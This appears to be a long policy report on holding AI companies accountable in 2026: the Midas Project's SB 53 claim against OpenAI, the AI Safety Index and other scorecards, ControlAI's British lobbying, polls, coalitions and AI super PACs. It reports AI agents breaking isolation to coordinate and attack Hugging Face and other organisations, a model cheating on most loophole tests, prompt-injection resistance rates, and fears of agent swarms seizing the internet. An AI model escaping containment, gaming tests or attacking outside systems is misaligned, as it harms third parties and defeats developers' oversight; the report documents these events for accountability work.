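Within five days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the allegation could become the first test of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and bans misleading statements about compliance.

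OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) includes a table that requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of models with "High" cybersecurity capability. These safeguards protect against a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place.

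OpenAI replied that it needs those safeguards only if a High model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. The company also conceded there that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, fell short of what a formal safeguards report would need.

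The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. The column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI's phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the next column, which describes the risks. A second table gives OpenAI some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy in a model that is also High in some category. But the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025 by someone with no stake in the dispute, interprets the first table as the Midas Project did. It says that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. If someone had asked OpenAI to resolve that uncertainty at the time, the company would have had to choose an interpretation ten months before the question mattered.

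It is harder to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that its cyberattack exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one of the test sets used by the security company Irregular.

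OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, but it took the lack of evidence there as a reason not to require the safeguards.

Whichever side is right about the wording, the Midas Project's legal case may rely on the wrong document. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law, and says the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. It is unclear whether the newer document was in force in February, though an archived copy from that month could settle this. If it was, the Midas Project would need to show that OpenAI breached it or made a misleading statement about compliance. OpenAI did not use this defence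 in its reply, as Nolan reported it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced no action on the allegation. His office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the office was still setting up its AI oversight unit at the time. Bonta has since announced an investigation of OpenAI, but Mission Local reports that this investigation concerns the Hugging Face break-in.

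Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. His criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the case also shows how much depends on clear drafting. Watchdogs could do more good by questioning each new framework the day it comes out than by waiting for a model release that seems to violate it.

### How the AI Safety Index works

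A scorecard applies the same questions to many companies. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators such as whether outsiders test a model before release.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. They judged each company against fixed standards, not against its rivals, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

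| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
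| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Readers can roughly reconstruct Anthropic's overall grade by averaging its six grades in this table. On the American scale, a B is worth 3.0 points and a C 2.0, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. Anthropic's grades are therefore worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55.

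The published score is 2.66, probably because the institute rounds scores down when it converts them to letters. It gave xAI an F for 0.65, just below the 0.7 that a D- is worth. Similarly, a domain score of 2.6 would appear as a C+ and count for only 2.3 in the sum above. Rounding down also makes OpenAI's 2.28 a C, which matches the institute's table, though the institute's text says C+.

The six domains have equal weights, but other weights are defensible. The next table shows the three highest scores, recalculated from the published letter grades.

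| Weighting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains equal | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Each domain weighted by its number of indicators | 2.68 | 2.19 | 2.10 |
| Information sharing left out | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| Existential safety counts for half, the other five for a tenth each | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.57 |

Someone who cares mostly about whether a company could control a far more capable AI would use weights like those in the last row, which give Anthropic a C. The three companies stay in the same order in every row. Anthropic leads OpenAI in every domain except risk assessment, so OpenAI would come first only if that domain counted for nearly everything. The order is less stable further down the ranking, where Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud and a little more weight on governance would probably reverse them.

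### Other ways to compare companies

The non-profit SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks, but in more detail. For SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. Because the weights are fixed, a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result, which the Future of Life Institute's method does not allow within a domain. Fixed weights also make the method rigid, since a framework could collect points for many small features and still lack the one that matters most.

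The two ratings are not independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading. If both organisations rate a framework poorly, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what companies' policies have in common, such as when to run tests, how to hold the company to its policy and how to update the policy. It also notes where companies differ, but doesn't grade them. Nvidia and Cohere, for instance, put more emphasis on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe alone. This is more useful than a grade to someone drafting a law or a framework, who needs to know what companies already accept, though companies may share an element because it is easy to adopt.

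Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, compares what developers disclose about their models. A developer could score well by fully describing a dangerous model, but the index does not claim to measure safety, so a high score is harder to misread.

All of these rely largely on documents. Gray Swan, a start-up, tests how models behave, and its results suggest that a single grade per company hides large differences in behaviour. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they process, which compromised them in about 2.5% of cases. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on 62.8% of tests that offered a loophole, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan says it pays for its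 public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates, so its independence deserves the same scrutiny as a non-profit's.

### What the grades can miss

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. In July it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. The same month, OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to the company that it had not made sure its test environment was isolated. The institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index before the incident became public, but a later deadline would not have solved the problem, because the risk assessment domain covers how widely a company tests its models and who takes part,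 and has no indicator for whether the models stay contained during the tests.

The index's reviewers also consider conduct where the public record is better. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could do this because former employees and journalists had made the facts public, whereas outsiders cannot easily learn whether a company ran a safety test badly.

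The choice of graders matters too. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53 and has reportedly received funding from the Future of Life Institute. Encode's general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but OpenAI could reasonably disagree. Other ties could favour the companies, since another grader, Robert Trager, works at GovAI, which advises AI companies. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot test whether any grader is unusually harsh. It could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

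A company can also tailor its published documents to the criteria it is scored on. The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advises each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". This is sensible if the aim is to get companies to make changes, but the easiest changes are often new paragraphs in a document. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are especially easy to satisfy or refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A company earns credit on one by answering the institute's own survey, and on the other by endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled.

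If all ten indicators counted equally, those two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. That would not change the top of the table, but it could by itself explain the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

Such an index might reward talking about safety more than achieving it. All three leaders score highest on information sharing, and leaving that domain out lowers each of their scores by 0.12 to 0.15. The institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Rewarding openness still makes sense, because nobody can check a company that publishes nothing.

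Openness can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only one to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after staff were already using the model widely. The institute told OpenAI to assess internal risks earlier, while companies that had not disclosed this information avoided that criticism. A scorecard could reduce this problem by marking "no evidence" separately from "bad evidence" and giving credit for an honest answer even when the practice it describes is poor.

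The largest gap in the public evidence concerns internal models. At least one of the models in the July incident was unreleased. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public knows about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, which suggests that a scorecard based on public evidence had not captured a problem common to several companies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases", and the summaries of internal risk that developers send to California are confidential.

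The grades are still reasonable evidence of what companies have committed to and how openly they report, but they are much weaker evidence of how safe a particular model is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned business customers against reading the grades as certificates.

### Whether companies respond to poor grades

Meta and xAI appear to have improved since the Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024. Meta failed in that index and xAI got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited both with "meaningful steps" towards structured safety frameworks.

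The order of events weakens the case that the grades caused this. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposal published two months before the first index, reported that 13 companies had already said they would publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta and xAI had signed that pledge in Seoul. Later, legal deadlines in California and the EU gave companies another reason to revise their frameworks. The index may have affected how much detail companies included, but they had decided to publish before it came out.

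Companies changed their practices less than their documents, and a low score evidently did not guarantee that a company would try to raise it. In 2025 the institute criticised xAI's framework for not specifying what would happen when a model crossed a danger threshold. In 2026 its reviewers made the same complaint and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey. Its overall grade fell from D to F.

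Meta is a better example of a company that changed its conduct after being graded. Besides rewriting its framework, it ran more internal tests and allowed more outside ones, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. Even in Meta's case, the public evidence doesn't show how much of the change was due to the grades rather than to new laws or new models.

The ratings also failed to prevent the highest-ranked companies from retreating on safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported from the July index that the top four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if risks grew too high. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework and kept its overall C+.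 If each framework is graded as it stands, a detailed one with a weakened promise can score higher than a thin one that never made the promise. Listing broken or withdrawn commitments in a separate column would make the retreat visible.

The clearest change in practice came after the break-in. In August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed the scaling of its models and stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These changes overlap with the index's advice in July that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. But OpenAI attributed them to its models' growing capabilities and the risks of testing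 them internally, which is a more plausible explanation than a reaction to a C grade.

Watchdogs also gained a new promise to check in August. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If a model did reach that threshold, as eWeek claimed in a headline, a watchdog should ask OpenAI which model it was, whether all work on it stopped, and which safeguards OpenAI had specified before work resumed. The watchdog should also save a copy of the April 2025 text before the new version replaces it.

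## Building public pressure and coalitions

A policy organisation that catches a company breaking a promise can publish what it found but cannot penalise the company. Politicians can change the law or press a regulator to act, and they are more likely to do so if they think voters care. Policy organisations have several ways to show politicians that the public is worried, or to make more people worried.

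| Tool | Whom it should move | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Journalists, and politicians who need to see that respectable people hold a view | Months of private persuasion | Signatories do nothing afterwards |
| Commissioned poll | Legislators and their campaign staff | A survey firm's fee | Readers distrust questions that an interested party wrote |
| Briefing | One legislator at a time | Skilled full-time staff | Companies reach ministers far more often |
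| Advertising | Voters in chosen states or districts | Often millions of dollars | The sponsor cannot tell whether it changed any minds |
| Local group | Legislators, through their own constituents | Volunteers' time, training and coordination | Members join for many different reasons |
| Protest | The public, through news coverage | Organisers' time and some risk to reputation | A small turnout makes the cause look weak |

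Campaigns to build public pressure vary widely in cost. The Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertisements aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The British campaign group ControlAI briefed well over a hundred UK parliamentarians with about three full-time staff. Protest is cheap but works indirectly. Elmore argued in *AMA* that protests change which policies the public takes seriously, which in turn affects elected officials.

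Emails from constituents are also cheap, but each one achieves little. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that these won five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. By contrast, about half of the uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI's staff signed its statement.

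A single letter to a politician has more influence when few other people write. In the LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an Australian volunteer recalled a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, another volunteer's single letter led to the offer of a meeting.

### Public statements since 2023

| Statement | Demand | Some of those who signed |
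|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories stop training the most advanced systems for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody develops it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
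| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | The same prohibition, plus off-switches, child protection, liability for companies and limits on monopolies | Bengio, Bannon, Rice, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers |
| Humans First letter, 2026 | President Trump orders compulsory safety tests before frontier models are released | Bannon, Amy Kremer of Humans First, dozens of pastors and activists |

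The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, the call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that would surpass people in most fields) and the declaration. The laboratories did not pause in 2023, and Musk founded a new one, xAI. The Center for AI Safety issued the short statement, which company heads could easily sign because it contained no specific demands.

The institute did not involve the companies in the declaration. About 90 people met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else was coming, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The attendees included union officials, religious leaders and Trump supporters.

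*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 named individuals and 313 organisations as signatories. The list of organisations is less impressive than its length suggests, because it repeats some names, such as the French safety group CeSIA, and includes small businesses. Scripps News reported more than a million signatures in September, but that count includes the general public. The campaign group Ekō collected public signatures with a petition.

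Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with an attack on billionaires and also mentions energy bills, propaganda and surveillance. Some signatories may not have read the clause on superintelligence. A million signatures are good evidence of discontent with AI companies, but a legislator could not safely assume that everyone who signed supports a ban.

The Humans First letter is narrower and probably more awkward for this administration. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, its signatories compared powerful models to nuclear material and aircraft, which companies cannot put into use without government checks. The signatories include Trump's former chief strategist, so the White House can't easily dismiss the demand for oversight as left-wing. Trump has not granted it, and his June order only asks developers for early access.

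### July to October 2026

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. After Hugging Face raised the alarm, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that some of its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the models connected to the internet, not to a deliberate escape.

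In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". People viewed his post 153 million times in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. A few hours later Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed within days with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that he agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also backed the essay, though other chief executives were less enthusiastic.

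President Trump rejected the idea the day after Altman's post. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also argued that the government already has great power over AI companies and that more restrictions could help China. More than 100 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the pre-election recess and work on AI safeguards, but he sent members home to campaign.

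By October, Anthropic was lobbying for its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop a release, but only if the model risked a catastrophe roughly as large as the state laws define. No other agency could order a halt. Anthropic says it has promoted these ideas since June, before the incidents became public.

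Policy organisations caused none of the events that drew the most attention. AI agents carried out the attacks, companies disclosed them, and company employees and executives issued the most widely read warnings. Years of writing about extinction risk may have shaped what those employees believed, but this influence is very hard to trace.

The organisations contributed mostly by preparing in advance. The declaration was already six months old. The Future of Life Institute brought Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders together at an assembly in Washington. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, called the outcry over Coxon's resignation "a prime opportunity" and said his organisation had already spent months showing congressional offices a draft ban.

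Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban in early September that goes further than ControlAI's. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also halt work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. Miotti says ControlAI's draft would not affect AI development other than superintelligence. He also rejects Amodei's proposed slowdown because he thinks a slower route to superintelligence leads to the same danger. A slowdown could still allow time to work out how to control such systems, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting one.

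Campaigners can damage their credibility by overstating incidents involving AI agents. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Scripps News that OpenAI's agents had been active "for months" without the company knowing. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the period at about a week. Aguirre may have had an earlier case in mind, since researchers have linked OpenAI agents to malicious software uploaded in May, but a hostile journalist would have treated his claim as an exaggeration.

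### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began approaching UK parliamentarians in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 first briefings up to February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. ControlAI then asked each politician to sign a public statement that mentions extinction risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

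Staff and MPs who saw an early draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word and got more than 100 signatures. The first ten came slowly, but after 40 or 50, existing supporters began to introduce colleagues. García Martínez learned to mention possible next steps early, after one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single member could do about the problem.

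By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters in UK legislatures. Ninety-three were at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Recruiting them took three staff 16 months, or roughly eight working days per supporter. lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns and ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed, but discloses belonging to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

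The ranking depends on counting all parliamentarians together. Among MPs alone, ControlAI gained about 35 supporters a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained them at about the same rate (192 in five and a half years), and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 in one year. ControlAI's result is still good for such a small team, because its issue, unlike climate change and EU membership, was new to most politicians.

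| Date in 2026 | Step in Parliament | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Labour MP Alex Sobel proposes powers to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency, with advice from ControlAI | The Commons had not considered it by May |
| Summer | Lord Clement-Jones proposes similar "kill switch" powers | The government rejects them |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted | The government declines to support it |
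| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20 | He later makes AI his main aim for the G20, without backing a ban |

The statement asks only for regulation, so supporting it does not necessarily mean supporting a ban. The September letter is a better measure of support for the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that its signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. But as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out, a bill like Sobel's seldom becomes law without government help. Such a bill mainly serves to put pressure on ministers.

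Ministers declined to support the ban in September but said they were exploring narrower action on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. In October the government proposed its own clause for a cybersecurity bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027.

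The timing suggests that the incidents did more than the briefings to change the government's position. ControlAI already had its 125 supporters in May, yet on 16 July a minister was still telling the Lords about a bill to make regulation favour growth. Burnham cited the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI's effect on Parliament is clearer, because it gave MPs a draft law and had already briefed many of those who spoke about it.

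Companies have much better access to ministers than campaign groups do. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Many of those meetings were presumably routine, but the difference matters because a campaign that has won over backbenchers still has to reach the people who write government bills.

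### What polls can show

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026 to accompany the declaration. The survey's questions differ a good deal from those in two independent surveys of the same year.

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Choose between two visions of AI | 80% for human control and accountability, 10% for speed and light rules |
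| Future of Life Institute, February | Should there be no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, October | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The 80% figure in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) comes from a choice that few people would find difficult. One option combined human control with protection for children, privacy and relationships, limits on concentrated power, and accountability for harm. The other combined fast progress with few rules and left markets to decide what works. Someone who wanted both strong child protection and rapid medical research had to choose between them, and would probably have picked the first.

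The question on superintelligence is more specific, but it states the condition for lifting the ban without mentioning the ban's drawbacks. Respondents might answer differently after hearing that China could develop superintelligence first, or that a ban might delay new medicines. Also, 22% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, which is a lot for a proposal that campaigners describe as overwhelmingly popular.

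The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, wider than the usual three or so for a sample of this size, probably because of the weighting. The poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people. This hardly matters when the gap is 70 points, but it would matter in a comparison of smaller groups.

The independent surveys confirm that most Americans are uneasy about AI, but neither result measures support for a ban. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, and someone who worries a little about extinction may not want Congress to do anything drastic. Both surveys took place after the July incidents, so they may have recorded more alarm than a February poll would have.

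Wiblin cites a poll finding that four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. This kind of result is more useful because the question mentions a drawback of the rules. An advocacy group that wants sceptics to believe its poll could also mention drawbacks, publish every question in full, and use its opponents' wording for half the sample.

Votes on data centres, like polls, can be ambiguous evidence of public concern about AI models. In November, US communities voted on about 45 ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes this mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The NBC exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so its results don't distinguish these worries from fear of the models themselves.

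### Catastrophic risk or present harms

Groups disagree about which harms to address first. Those who worry about catastrophe argue that extinction is irreversible and could be only a few years away, so progress on anything else might be worthless. Those who focus on present harms answer that chatbots, deepfakes and surveillance are already hurting people. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and three other AI researchers responded to the pause letter by arguing that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted from exploited workers and the growing power of a few companies.

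The groups disagree partly about how soon catastrophe might come. July's events strengthened the case for urgency by showing that companies could lose control of agents, but they did not show that extinction was close. The groups also disagree about whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. García Martínez found that sexualised deepfakes led some MPs to ask whether existing law was adequate and to look further into AI. This is one campaigner's experience, but it suggests that concern about a present harm can lead to concern about a larger one.

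Working with other organisations gives groups focused on catastrophic AI risk millions of potential allies and a way to reach politicians who distrust technologists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned, argues that the AI safety community raised the alarm before it had a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action. Unions, parents' groups and churches could offer worried people something more constructive to do than violence.

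Recruiting people with varied concerns about AI makes a group's message less distinct. A PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group's volunteers try to bring every meeting with a politician back to extinction risk, but one commenter said PauseAI's British branch seemed to do this much less.

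Groups focused on present harms gain money, publicity and the support of famous scientists, but in return they lend their names to claims they may not believe. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, supported only "the spirit" of the declaration's principles and attached its own statement. The institute stressed AI's limitations and said AI does not replace workers' knowledge and experience. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence fear almost the opposite, that AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything.

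Both sides signed despite that disagreement. Both want independent testing, honest claims about what AI can do, and companies to pay for the harm they cause. But the union institute also wants collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research, which the declaration does not promise. If the allies win only new rules on catastrophic risk, the unions will have used their influence to advance other groups' priority rather than their own. Differences like these have already divided allies over preemption.

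Who leads a coalition also matters. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with more than 50 member organisations, has a steering committee of five: the research institute Mila, Omidyar, Ergo Impact, the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. None of these is a union, a church or a parents' group. A group focused on present harms that is invited to join such a coalition could ask for a seat on the committee, or for a written promise that the leaders will not drop the group's main demand without consulting it.

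### Do grassroots groups get too little money?

PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups in several countries, calls movement-building "badly neglected" and one of the best ways to spend money on reducing AI risk. It had told supporters that its funds would last only until October 2026, according to a reader's comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. García Martínez makes a similar complaint about advocacy in general, citing a 2025 estimate that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

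Public campaigning is short of paid staff to train and coordinate volunteers, although the Future of Life Institute's $8 million of advertising shows that the field as a whole has money. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and then handled the first meeting badly. The volunteer's group now shares sample emails and sends experienced people to meetings with volunteers. A small grant could pay for this kind of help.

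Nobody knows the right ratio of researchers to advocates, so a ratio of three to one does not show that advocacy deserves more money. Other British campaigns offer mixed evidence about mass movements. Friends of the Earth got some 200,000 people to write to their MPs from 2005, and Parliament passed a climate law in 2008. Greenpeace collected 223,737 voter pledges with several hundred staff, but lgonza found that this led to only modest contact with politicians. The more important difference may be that Friends of the Earth was asking for a particular bill.

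A critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that skilled political actors take over movements whose founders have less skill. AI companies might, for example, set up a consortium that blocks everyone else's research and exempts their own. The critic cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain US railroads but which the railroads may have ended up using against competitors. PauseAI replied that a precise demand, trained local leaders and independence from political parties would make a takeover harder. The precise demand seems especially important given Anthropic's draft bill, because a company that has already drafted a bill can benefit from public alarm that others created.

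Some donors also have doubts about particular groups. One commenter refused to fund PauseAI US because of Elmore's personal attacks on others in AI safety, and would not fund the international PauseAI either while it shared the name. Another commenter had read the same posts and liked much of what she wrote. The two organisations have separate leaders, but a politician who meets a volunteer from one is unlikely to know that.

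## Spending on elections

Politicians find it harder to ignore a group that may spend millions of dollars on the next election than to ignore a petition. Two networks relied on this pressure in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future backed candidates who want a single, light national rule for AI, and Public First backed candidates who want stricter safeguards.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and planned to spend $100 million on friendly Democrats and Republicans, according to Fortune (2025). A month earlier, the Senate had refused to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had rewarded allies and attacked critics in 2024. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future.

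Both networks also hoped to influence politicians in races where they spent nothing. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) that Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect attacks if they wrote AI laws without the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

### How each network divides the work

| Job | Public First | Leading the Future |
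|---|---|---|
| Collect most of the money | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit | Leading the Future, a super PAC |
| Advertise to Democrats | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Advertise to Republicans | Defending Our Values PAC | American Mission |
| Campaign on policy | Public First Action | Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) |
| Other | Public First PAC, a bipartisan super PAC that passes most of its money to the party arms | Building the Future, for candidates who favour data centres |

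The separate party arms let one network make opposite appeals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One arm of Leading the Future praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms likewise praised or criticised President Trump depending on the audience.

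The policy arms can make support look more spontaneous than it is. Build American AI said it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to collect their details.

### Independence from the industry

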